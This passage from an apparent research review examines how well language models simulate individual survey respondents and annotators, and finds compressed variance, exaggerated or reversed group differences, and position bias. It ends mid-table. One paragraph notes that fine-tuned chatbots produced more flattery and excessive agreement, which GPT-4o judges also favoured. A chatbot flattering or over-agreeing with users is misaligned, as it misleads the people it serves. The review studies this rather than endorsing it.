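These figures give a rough idea of how much the megastudy simulation compressed differences between people. Centring GPT-4.1's answers on their own average for each question raises the squared correlation to 5.7%. After centring, a person who answered 30 points above the human average got a simulated answer only 4 or 5 points above the simulated average, a compression factor of about 0.15, compared with 0.375 in case B of the previous section. But the persona prompt also gives the model the person's age directly, so the simulated age gap could be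 much larger than 15% of the human gap, or even exceed it.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

The last two columns of the table compare the simulation with predicting the item mean for everyone. Accuracy is essentially 100 minus the average distance between predicted and real answers on a 100-point scale, although the exact scoring differs between datasets. The item mean, which uses no information about the individual, scored higher than the simulation in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

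A prediction can score well in this way because most people are fairly close to the average. The ratings of the annotators in the previous section have an average of 60, a standard deviation of 25 and an 8-point age gap. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, predicting 60 for everyone gives an average error of 20 points and an accuracy of 80. Predicting 64 for older annotators and 56 for younger ones reproduces the age gap but raises accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. A simulation could therefore lose an attribute link entirely with almost no effect on its accuracy.

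Correlating one person's real and simulated answers across many questions has the same weakness. Nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, so predicting the average answer to each question is enough to produce a good correlation. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with a participant's answers across questions, compared with 0.42 for the averages of other people's answers.

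Matching group totals is even easier. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a simulation that assigns A to a random 60% of them gets the total right but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Shuffling a perfect set of simulated answers among the participants would preserve the distribution of answers to each question but remove every link between participants' attributes and their answers.

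Many published evaluations would not detect this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of human respondents. Thirty-five checked only averages or similar group-level measures, and 11 also tested distributions. Only six compared each participant's answers with their own simulated answers across several questions, and none of the six used the item mean as a baseline. One of them, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, reported that agents built from two-hour interviews were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers two weeks later. That figure alone does not show that the agents closely copied each person, because in Twin-2K-500 the item mean was 93% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, while GPT-4.1-mini was 89% as accurate.

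Low individual accuracy does not by itself show that attribute links are wrong. A model that returned the correct average for every persona could predict individuals badly and, as the previous section showed, still preserve the gap for every attribute in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues provide a way to check whether this happened. They fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for predicting from many variables, to the survey records behind the personas. They trained it on some participants' answers to each question and used it to predict the answers of others. The squared correlation between its predictions and individual deviations was 9.0% in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models.

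The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to the question. But a simulation that returned the correct average answer for each persona would do at least as well, because no prediction from the same records can have a higher squared correlation with people's answers. So the language models must have misrepresented how some of the facts in the personas relate to those answers.

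The spread of the simulated answers supports the same conclusion. If the records explain about 9% of the variance, correct averages for each persona would have a standard deviation about 0.3 times that of people's answers. GPT-4.1's ratio was 0.63, even at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's output. Its answers therefore varied less than real people's, but about twice as much as the regression suggests they should have, given what the personas contained. Since random noise would explain little of the excess, most of it must come from how the model responded to the personas.

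### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

More detailed personas help, but with diminishing returns. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1's squared correlation with individual deviations in the megastudy was 0.1%. Demographic facts alone raised it to 2.2%, and a psychological summary of the person raised it only to 2.5%. The full record of about 2,100 tokens, including personality measures, cognitive tests and economic choices, raised it to 4.4%. On the person-by-item signal, demographics alone achieved almost three-quarters of what the full record did.

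Newer models did no better. With the full record and default settings, GPT-4.1 scored 3.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1%, DeepSeek 3.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and GPT-5 2.2%. Instructing GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made little difference at temperature zero. These results show that advances in general ability up to late 2025 had not improved predictions of individuals. They do not rule out improvement in the 2026 generation, because all the models Ahn and colleagues name here date from 2025 or earlier.

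*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new examples. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, its predictions became more varied but did not match the individual participants any better. The spread of the predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which would look like a success if nothing else were checked. However, the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations, and its average error on the item means grew from 9 to 20 points. The recovered signal fell even more, from 5.7% to 0.5%, for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini tested on Twin-2K-500.

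The SocSci210 results show that testing a model on the studies used to train it can exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. The developers trained Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the 210 studies. Its squared correlation with individual deviations was 7.6% on those studies but 0.7% on the 40 left out of training. A second version, trained by comparing better and worse answers, scored 3.7% and 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini, without either kind of training, scored 1.5% and 1.8%. Fine-tuning therefore clearly helped only on questions for which the developers already had human answers.

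### GPT-4o in place of 497 annotators

All this evidence concerns survey questions and experiments. PRISM-X tested simulated judgements of chatbot conversations, which are closer to the data used for training. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, simulated 497 of the participants across 1,855 trials, using the persona prompts described earlier. As in the human experiment, it ranked four chatbots: a standard Llama model, two versions fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, and one with information about the user in its prompt.

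Kirk and colleagues ran the simulation in two main ways. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the harder one, it received only the general topic, held its own conversations with the four chatbots, and ranked those.

| | Correlation with overall human scores | Average Kendall's tau | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the human conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
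| GPT-4o holds its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| People's own ratings against their rankings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The overall scores come from a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to full rankings and estimates each chatbot's chance of coming first. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are weaker evidence than they look because they are calculated from only four points, and two of the chatbots were clearly ahead of the others. The simulation given the human conversations ranked the top two in the wrong order, though people barely distinguished between them.

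For individuals, GPT-4o ordered 61% of pairs as the person did in the easier version and about 56% in the harder one, compared with 50% for guessing. A more revealing baseline is to give every participant the ranking that was most popular overall. Based on the human win rates that Kirk and colleagues report, this would achieve an average tau of about 0.18 and identify the person's favourite in about 31% of cases. GPT-4o did modestly better than this when it read the real conversations. When it held its own conversations, it picked the favourite about as well as the baseline but did worse on the full ranking.

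The fixed ranking benefits from information that GPT-4o did not have about which chatbot is which and how people voted. But some of GPT-4o's advantage in the easier version may come from differences in quality that any reader would notice, even without a persona.

Shared preferences help to explain how the overall ranking could be right when individual rankings were so poor. People and GPT-4o both favoured conversations with longer and more specific replies, flattery and excessive agreement. The fine-tuned chatbots produced more of all of these. A simulation that responds to these widely liked features can identify the most popular chatbots without predicting which people will disagree.

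Outdated profiles are unlikely to be the main problem, because 92% of participants said that their description of what they wanted from an AI still reflected their preferences two years later. The simulated conversations, however, matched the real ones poorly. GPT-4o drifted towards standard policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. Conversations by different simulated users were also far more alike than those of different people. But GPT-4o's choice of topic cannot be the whole explanation, because tau stayed at about 0.1 even when it was given the participant's real opening message.

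The order in which GPT-4o saw the chatbots had a large effect on its rankings, even though its prompt included an explicit instruction not to let order influence them. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so each position should have received 25% of first places. People gave each position between 23% and 29%. GPT-4o gave 34% to the first chatbot and 15% to the last when it read the human conversations, and 45% and 7% after its own conversations.

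Because the order was random, this bias did not favour any chatbot overall, which helped keep the aggregate results accurate. For an individual annotator, it acts like the random mistakes in recorded choices described earlier, which shrink the gaps between groups. Repeating a simulated judgement in the same order would reproduce the bias, so the judge could look reliable even if much of its verdict depended on position. Averaging over different orders would reduce the bias but would not recover the individual tastes that the simulation had missed.

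## Which attribute links weaken and which are exaggerated

The link between an attribute and a preference depends only on average differences between groups, so a simulation can get it right even if it misjudges most individuals. Researchers have compared simulated and human group differences in opinion surveys, workplace questionnaires, and ratings of tweets and emails. They found that simulations exaggerate some differences and understate others, and that the effect of a single attribute can be too strong on one question and too weak on another.

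### How large the human links are

The differences that a simulation has to reproduce are small. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) studied English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people as sexist or not. They estimated that gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance in the labels, far less than the content of the tweets. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites Hu and Collier (2024) as finding that persona variables explain under 10% of the variation in annotation data. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues that found no relevant association between annotators' backgrounds and their labels.

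Opinion surveys give similar figures. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used 31 recorded facts about each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to predict their answers to 15 attitude questions. Country accounted for about 6% of the variance in their answers, nine demographic and household facts for another 6%, and 21 statements about personal values for 7%.

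Percentages of variance make these links sound more trivial than they are. The 8-point gap between older and younger annotators in the earlier example explains only 2.6% of the variance in their ratings. But small links are hard to measure, even in people. With 100 annotators in each age group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would be about ±7 points. Many studies have fewer people than that in their smaller groups, so a human gap of 2 points and a simulated gap of 4 may differ only by chance.

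Weak links are also hard for a model to learn. Orlikowski and colleagues assembled 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people and trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, to predict them. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the text improved the predictions, but adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. For annotators outside the training data, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly used unusual combinations of attributes to recognise individuals. This suggests that there was little for the model to learn about the groups, though their average judgements may still have differed slightly, since a small gap barely affects predictive accuracy.

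### Political identity

The idea that models exaggerate the influence of politics draws heavily on a 2023 experiment. Political scientists gave the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model rated each persona's feelings towards parties and social groups from 0 to 100, and the researchers ran the same regressions on the human and simulated ratings. The coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and 32% of those (about 15% of all cases) had opposite signs.

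The coefficients for ideology were the closest to the human ones, while those for party were generally too large. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. The coefficients for the other attributes were much further from the human ones, and some changed sign. However, the experiment gave political attributes an unusually prominent role because the prompt stated each person's party and ideology, and many of the questions were about parties and ideological groups.

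The evidence on climate change is less clear. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3, the profiles of 978 Americans and compared the simulated answers to 20 questions with the real ones. They then measured how the error varied with each attribute, holding the others constant. Relative to the error for moderates, the models underestimated the climate concern of very conservative people by 7.7 points on a 100-point scale and that of liberals by 2.9 points. The difference for ordinary conservatives was a 1-point overestimate, which is indistinguishable from zero.

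These errors widen the gap between liberals and very conservative people by about 5 points, but narrow the gap between liberals and ordinary conservatives by about 4. Llama 3 overestimated the concern of conservatives by 7.5 points, which weakens the link between ideology and concern, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 2.7 points, which strengthens the link. Among very conservative respondents, the models underestimated the concern of Black respondents by 15.5 points on average and that of White respondents by only 1.1.

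Across all the demographic groups in the survey, simulated averages were closer together than human ones, and individual simulated answers had 28% less variance. This conflicts with the exaggeration Smith reported for Pew. Neither tendency holds generally, and the influence of politics is exaggerated at most for some questions and some models.

### The attribute closest to the question

Suchecki and Florès offer a better explanation of when exaggeration occurs. In October 2026, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini simulate each of their 14,000 Europeans. The persona prompts contained the same 31 facts as the human analysis but said nothing about party or ideology. Each prompt asked one question, so the model could not see its earlier answers. Suchecki and Florès then calculated how much variation in the answers each part of the persona explained, as a fraction of the total variance in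 the human answers:

| Part of the persona | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Nine demographic and household facts | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| 21 personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |
| Whole persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |

Values explain four to five times as much variance in the simulated answers as in the human ones. Variance is in squared units, so differences in answers grow by roughly the square root of such ratios, and those linked to values are about twice as large as they should be. Differences linked to demographic facts are also nearly twice as large as they should be in Gemini's answers, but only about a sixth too large in GPT-5-mini's. Country differences are about a fifth too large in Gemini's answers and a fifth too small in GPT-5-mini's. Inconsistent answers from people cannot explain these discrepancies,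 because random noise in an outcome does not change how much variance the persona explains. The figures are averages over 15 questions and do not measure whether a link has the right sign.

The models relied most on the value closest in meaning to the question. On whether people feel a personal responsibility to reduce climate change, the importance of caring for nature accounted for 54% of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and 62% in GPT-5-mini's, but 25% in people's. On whether the government should reduce income differences, a belief in equal treatment accounted for 48% in Gemini's answers and 67% in GPT-5-mini's, but 14% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers to both questions.

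This could also explain the 2023 result. Party and ideology were the attributes most closely related to questions about Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, so a model that relies on the most obvious cue would overuse them. But models don't always overuse obvious cues, since some underused ideology in the climate survey, where it is also an obvious cue.

The strength of a link also depends on what else the prompt contains. Suchecki and Florès repeated the experiment with 1,000 personas, removing the attributes on which GPT-5-mini had relied most. When they removed only the top attribute, the model relied most on the second-ranked one for 13 of the 15 questions. In the climate study, the models exaggerated the gender gap when the prompt gave a person's gender but not their race, overestimating women's concern relative to men's by 13.5 points. Given the full profile, they weakened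 the gap on the same questions, underestimating women's relative concern by 2.1 points.

A link can also be too weak because the model gives nearly every persona the same answer. Asked how interested they were in politics, 33% of the Europeans chose "quite interested", but Gemini chose it for 80% of the personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%. The persona explained about half as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and about a quarter as much in GPT-5-mini's. The link was exaggerated on whether children should learn obedience, where the variance between personas alone was larger than the total variance among real people.

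### Flattened groups

A simulation can also make the members of a group too alike, which critics call flattening, even if it gets the group's average right. In the European data, people with the same recorded attributes disagreed with each other far more than their simulated counterparts did. As a fraction of the total human variance, the variance that the persona did not explain was 0.81 in people's answers, 0.26 in Gemini's and 0.15 in GPT-5-mini's.

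Correlations are a poor guide to the size of group differences when a model's answers vary less than people's. The variance of GPT-5-mini's answers was only 0.615 of the human variance. Country explained 0.037 of that 0.615, or 6%, the same percentage as in people. An analyst comparing correlations would therefore conclude that GPT-5-mini had reproduced the link with country, although its country differences were about a fifth too small. Its demographic differences were about a sixth too large, but the corresponding correlation would be about 50% too high.

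The problem persists in newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, 30 times each. They compared "slow" sampling, which spreads the questions over several prompts, with "fast" sampling, which asks them all at once. The standard deviation of the simulated answers averaged only 24% of that of the human answers with slow sampling and 23% with fast sampling. The simulated answers did not vary at all on seven questions about ethics, including whether theft or bribery is ever justifiable, and one about immigration. Every attribute link on those eight questions must therefore be exactly zero in the simulated data, whatever its size among Singaporeans.

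The model's answers varied much more on homosexuality, where it kept 70% of the human spread with slow sampling. Lam and colleagues suggest that it identified the subject as divisive in Singapore. If models' answers vary mainly on subjects they identify as controversial, then links on uncontroversial questions are the most likely to disappear.

### Race and gender

A stereotype is a difference that the model attributes to a group whether or not people in that group show it. In the climate survey, White and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same ethnicity, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models simulated women as more concerned than men in all three groups. They understated the gender gap among White respondents by 3 points and reversed it among Black respondents. Kim and colleagues note that a check of the overall gender gap would have missed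 this.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared human and simulated ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets. The human ratings came from 971 annotators and the simulated ones from 23 models with downloadable weights, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Each model rated the texts without a persona and then with personas such as "Black" or "woman".

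Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each persona moved a model's ratings and compared this with how far the real group's average was from everyone's. However, some of the movement had nothing to do with the group. On politeness, the White persona raised ratings by 5.1 points on a 100-point scale, although White annotators' average was almost the same as the overall one. A shift shared by all personas cancels out when one group is subtracted from another, and what remains is the attribute link. The following gaps result from doing this with the averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report for people and for instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, as chatbots do:

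| Task | Groups compared | Human gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.3 | 4.3 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | 2.9 | −4.8 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | 4.3 | 4.7 |
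| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −3.0 | 1.8 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | 2.9 | 1.4 |

In the simulated ratings, the gap between Black and White annotators is about 50% too large for offensiveness, roughly right for intimacy and reversed for politeness. The gender gap for intimacy is half its real size. Real men and women gave nearly identical offensiveness ratings, but the models simulated women as rating comments more offensive than men did.

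How well a persona appears to match human annotators depends on the comparison used. Occhipinti and colleagues present the Asian persona on politeness as a clear failure because it raised the ratings, whereas Asian annotators rated emails below the overall average. But the White persona raised the ratings even more, so the simulated gap between Asian and White annotators is close to the human one. That closeness matters to an analyst estimating an attribute link, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the correct average for Asian annotators.

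The human gaps are uncertain. Brown and colleagues, who used the same offensiveness data, report that only 65 of the 262 annotators did not identify as White, so the gaps of 1 to 3 points between ethnic groups could easily be due to chance. The false gender gap is better supported because the data contain similar numbers of men and women.

Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the stereotypes about offensiveness. In the base models, which lack this training, the gap between Black and White personas was 7.5 points, close to the human 7.0, and women's ratings exceeded men's by only 1.8 points. But the base models reversed the gap between Black and White annotators on politeness and shrank it to less than half the human size on intimacy.

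### Job role, education and age

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared answers from 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with those of 263 Lithuanian employees who completed questionnaires about organisational change, engagement and performance in 2020. They changed only one fact in a persona, such as turning a manager into a non-manager, and had the model answer again.

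Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the models did not exaggerate group differences on average. Changing the job role moved the models' answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, nearly always in the right direction, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Switching education between university and secondary school moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a human difference of 0.44. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, and the men and women surveyed did not detectably differ.

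This is the best evidence that a persona prompt can produce gaps of about the right size, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the average covers large differences between models, whose shifts for job role ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 standard deviations. Second, the human education gap rests on only 15 people with secondary education and could be chance. Third, the swap changes only the role, while real managers may also differ from other employees in age, education or sector, and some of the human gap may come from those differences. If role alone explains less than 0.46 in people, a shift of 0.49 is an exaggeration, and the total gap between simulated managers and non-managers could be larger still.

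Education has a stronger effect in some surveys, so the evidence does not support a general rule that models ignore it. In the European study, years of education was the most important attribute for both models on questions about confidence in one's ability to take part in politics, accounting for 23% and 24% of the predictable variation in their answers. Among people, it accounted for 15% and ranked second to country.

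There is less evidence about age. In the climate survey, the models underestimated older people's concern slightly more than younger people's, but a 40-year difference in age changed the error by only 2 points. Without the difference in concern between older and younger human respondents, that figure cannot show whether the models lost a large or small share of the link.

### Country

The link between country and simulated answers can disappear when the prompt doesn't name the country. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 European countries with Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. When the personas contained only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 across 42 questions. Adding the country's name raised it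 to 0.52, and adding more personal details didn't consistently improve it.

Wang interprets this as the model applying a general assumption about the country without adjusting it to the person. The assumption can still help rank countries, but averaging neighbouring countries' real answers, which requires no language model, ranked them about as well and came closer to their actual averages.

On some questions, the models ranked the countries backwards when the prompt gave a numerical scale without explaining what its ends meant. Describing the endpoints in words stopped this. A negative correlation with the human averages can therefore mean that the model reversed the scale, even if its assumptions about the countries are reasonable.

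### Correlations between judgements

A correlation between two judgements differs from a link between an attribute and a judgement. For example, people who support higher taxes may also support stronger environmental rules, whatever their age or country. Models often make such opinions correlate too strongly, but this alone does not mean that the models exaggerate differences between groups.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, on 52 attitude questions. The simulated opinions were substantially more correlated with one another than the human ones. Accounting for the persona's attributes reduced these correlations much more in the simulated data than in the human data. This suggests that the models derive many opinions from the same few facts about a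 person, which would strengthen both the correlations between opinions and the links between attributes and opinions.

The European study found a similar loss of variety. Suchecki and Florès calculated how many independent patterns the answers to the 15 questions contained. The result would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and 1 if all the answers rose and fell together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The models answered each question in a separate prompt, so they could not have adjusted their answers to fit earlier ones.

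Some of this extra coherence may arise because simulated answers lack the noise in human ones. If people's answers to each of two questions have a reliability of 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between their stable views appears as only 0.3 in the survey. A perfectly consistent simulation of those views would show 0.5 and seem to exaggerate the link. But noise cannot explain all of the extra coherence, because the models also linked things that seemed unrelated in people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked seven indirect relationships that were not significant in the Lithuanian human survey, and four of them were significant in the simulated data.

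Simulated answers often inflate associations, but not always. Lam and colleagues scored the association between pairs of answers from 0 to 1. In GPT-5.4's answers, associations between ethical judgements were too strong by an average of 0.06 with slow sampling and 0.02 with fast sampling. Associations between opinions on immigration were too weak, by 0.17 with slow sampling and 0.12 with fast sampling. Lam and colleagues had to leave out questions on which all the simulated answers were identical, because associations cannot be measured without variation.

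### Studies that find little bias

Some studies find only small differences in how often a model agrees with different groups of annotators. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all released in 2024, label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness in four datasets. They tested whether the models' agreement with an annotator depended on the annotator's gender, race or education. The estimated probability of agreeing with any one group was between 0.46 and 0.55. The groups that the models agreed with more also varied by dataset. The models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among people about a text predicted the models' agreement with an annotator far better than the annotator's demographics did.

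This is good evidence against a large, uniform preference for one group's views. It is weaker evidence about attribute links, because Brown and colleagues used no personas, so the models' labels could not vary with the annotator. The study also combined all non-White annotators into one group, which can hide differences among them. In the politeness data, Black annotators' average was 2.8 points above the overall average and Asian annotators' was 2.7 points below it, so these differences largely cancel out when the groups are combined.

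Occhipinti and colleagues, who used some of the same data, found that models without a persona were closer to White annotators than to Black ones. But for instruction-tuned models, the average difference was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. The two studies' estimates of the size of the bias are closer than their conclusions suggest.

Adding personas often does little to improve agreement. Mohammadi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models on the sexism labels and found that simple persona prompts often failed to help and sometimes made the results worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes with five small open models. Agreement was usually highest with one to three attributes and lower with all of them. On toxicity, Mistral-7B did best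 when the prompt gave annotators' LGBTQ status and political affiliation, but agreement rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes.

The peak at one to three attributes may be partly due to selection. With eight attributes, as in the toxicity data, there are 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set. The best of many combinations will tend to beat a single one even if the differences are random. The attributes with the most influence on human labels did not reliably improve agreement, so an analyst cannot assume that a model will handle an attribute well just because it matters to people.

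Agreement can also improve while an attribute link remains wrong. In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, models without a persona gave emails an average politeness rating of 38 out of 100, compared with 58 from people. Most personas raised the ratings, which brought them closer to the human average and improved agreement. But only five of the 11 personas examined shifted the ratings in the same direction that the group actually differed from other people. The improvement came mostly from correcting ratings that had been too low for everyone.

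### From opinions to preferences over AI answers

None of these comparisons of human and simulated gaps used people's preferences between chatbot answers. Most used opinion surveys, and the annotation studies used tweets, comments and emails. The closest evidence comes from one of Orlikowski and colleagues' five tasks, in which 104 annotators judged the safety of 350 conversations between people and an AI. Attributes did not help the trained model predict new annotators' judgments in that task either. GPT-4o's simulation of PRISM participants concerned chatbot conversations, but the results described earlier measure agreement with individuals, not the size of the gaps between groups.

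Flattening probably also occurs in preference data, since it appears with many models and many kinds of question. The direction of error for a particular attribute is much less certain. A survey question usually has an obvious subject, so a model can look for a related fact in the persona. But two chatbot answers may differ mainly in length, detail or tone, and a persona that lists someone's age and country gives no obvious clue to which they would prefer. If models rely on whichever fact seems most closely related, they may miss real group differences on such pairs and exaggerate them when the answers concern abortion or immigration.

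PRISM could provide the human data for a test, but the simulated annotators would need to read the same conversations as the real ones so that differences in topic do not distort the gaps.

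## Adjusting for reliability

A test of that kind needs human ratings, whereas running a model twice costs almost nothing. If random variation between runs were the only fault in simulated judgements, an analyst could measure it from repeated runs and correct a weakened correlation without any human data. Charles Spearman published the formula for this correction in 1904.

### Spearman's formula

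Suppose that two measures each consist of a true score plus an error, and that the errors are independent of each other and of both true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between the measures, but they do increase each measure's variance. If a measure has reliability $\rho$, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ times that of its true score. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

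$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40.

For an attribute link, the attribute's reliability is 1 because the analyst knows exactly which age or country the prompt contained. The formula therefore divides only by the square root of the judgement's reliability.

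The independence assumption can fail when both measures are simulated judgements from the same response, because an error in that response may affect both. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found this in a different setting. They compared two scores for how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, and errors in scores from the same training run had a correlation of 0.28. In their simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 inflated the estimate by 0.15. They avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different runs. An analyst studying simulated opinions on taxes and the environment could similarly take the two opinions from different responses.

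### What counts as a repeated measurement

Reliability depends on what changes between one measurement and the next. Psychologists estimate it in three main ways, and each has a counterpart for models.

The first way to estimate reliability is to ask the same people again later, as Twin-2K-500 did. The equivalent for a model is to run the same prompt again. The answers can then differ only because of randomness in the model's output. At temperature zero there is hardly any, so the estimated reliability approaches 1 however poor the answers are.

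Another approach is to ask several questions about the same thing and see how closely the answers go together. The usual statistic for this internal consistency is *Cronbach's alpha*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,(V - S)}{(k-1)\,V}$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $V$ is the variance of people's total scores, and $S$ is the sum of the variances of the individual questions. If the answers are unrelated, $V$ equals $S$ and alpha is 0. For a model, the questions can be different wordings of one prompt.

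Rewording a prompt reveals variation that rerunning it does not. Li and Ni tested 15 open models of up to 7 billion parameters on benchmark questions, using 32 prompts that differed in wording, the order of the answer options and whether they included two worked examples. They scored the models without randomness, so repeating a prompt would always give the same result. But when they used a single prompt to measure how hard each question was for a model, the reliability was at most 0.65 for every model.

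Some changes to a prompt alter the question. On one benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B without worked examples but 16.6 points lower with them. Li and Ni recommend reporting such results separately instead of averaging them. In a persona prompt, replacing "aged 65" with "65 years old" repeats the measurement, whereas adding the person's country gives the model new information about them.

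A wording can also raise everyone's ratings by the same amount. This doesn't affect the correlation with age within that wording. But if the analyst ignores which wording produced which rating, the shift looks like noise, which makes the reliability estimate too low and the correction too large.

The third method compares raters who judge the same thing. For simulated annotators, this means having different models play the same person. But models often learn from similar text, and this method counts any mistake they share as reliable.

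### Averaging instead of correcting

If one run has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ runs has reliability

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. In case A of the earlier example, which added random noise to each human rating, a single run has a reliability of 0.735. Averaging five runs raises it to 0.93, and averaging 20 raises it to 0.98. The correlation with age group rises from 0.137 to 0.155 and then to 0.159, almost the human value of 0.16.

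Psychologists can't ask someone the same question 20 times and expect independent answers, so they need a formula to correct for random noise. With a simulated annotator, the analyst can usually remove most of that noise by averaging more runs. Correcting a correlation based on averaged runs requires the reliability of the average. Dividing the five-run correlation of 0.155 by the square root of the single-run reliability would give 0.18, which is too high.

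### Agreement between runs and agreement with people

Here is what Spearman's formula does to the three simulations from the earlier example, if cases B and C both have a run-to-run reliability of 0.9:

| Simulation | Correlation with age group | Run-to-run reliability | Corrected correlation | Human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: random noise | 0.137 | 0.735 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Case B: pulled towards the average | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
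| Case C: stereotypes | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The correction works in case A because all of the error changes from run to run. In case B, the ratings have a variance of 225, about 137 of which is noise unrelated to the human ratings. With a reliability of 0.9, only 22.5 of that 137 changes between runs. The rest is the same in every run, so repeating the runs can't separate it from a real preference.

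In case C, the correction makes the result worse. The stereotype is the same in every run, so the formula treats it as part of the true score and removes only the noise that was partly hiding it.

The right divisor in cases A and B is the correlation between the simulated and human ratings. It is 0.857 in case A, which equals the square root of the reliability, but only 0.625 in case B, where the square root of the reliability is 0.949. Dividing 0.10 by 0.625 gives the correct 0.16. An analyst needs human ratings to calculate this correlation, and even then the method fails in case C because the age in the prompt affects the rating directly.

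A model's judgments can therefore be very consistent and still differ from people's. High run-to-run reliability guarantees that Spearman's correction will be small, but it is only weak evidence that the original correlation was right.

### Digital twins and McDonald's omega

Zhang and Ma (2026) applied the correction to simulated personality scores in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They had four models answer a 44-question personality test as participants in Twin-2K-500 and correlated the simulated trait scores with the real ones. They estimated the reliability of both sets of scores with *McDonald's omega*, a measure of internal consistency that, unlike alpha, allows some questions to reflect a trait more strongly than others.

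These are the correlations for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, the best of the four models overall:

| Trait | Full persona, observed | Full persona, corrected | Demographics only, observed | Demographics only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
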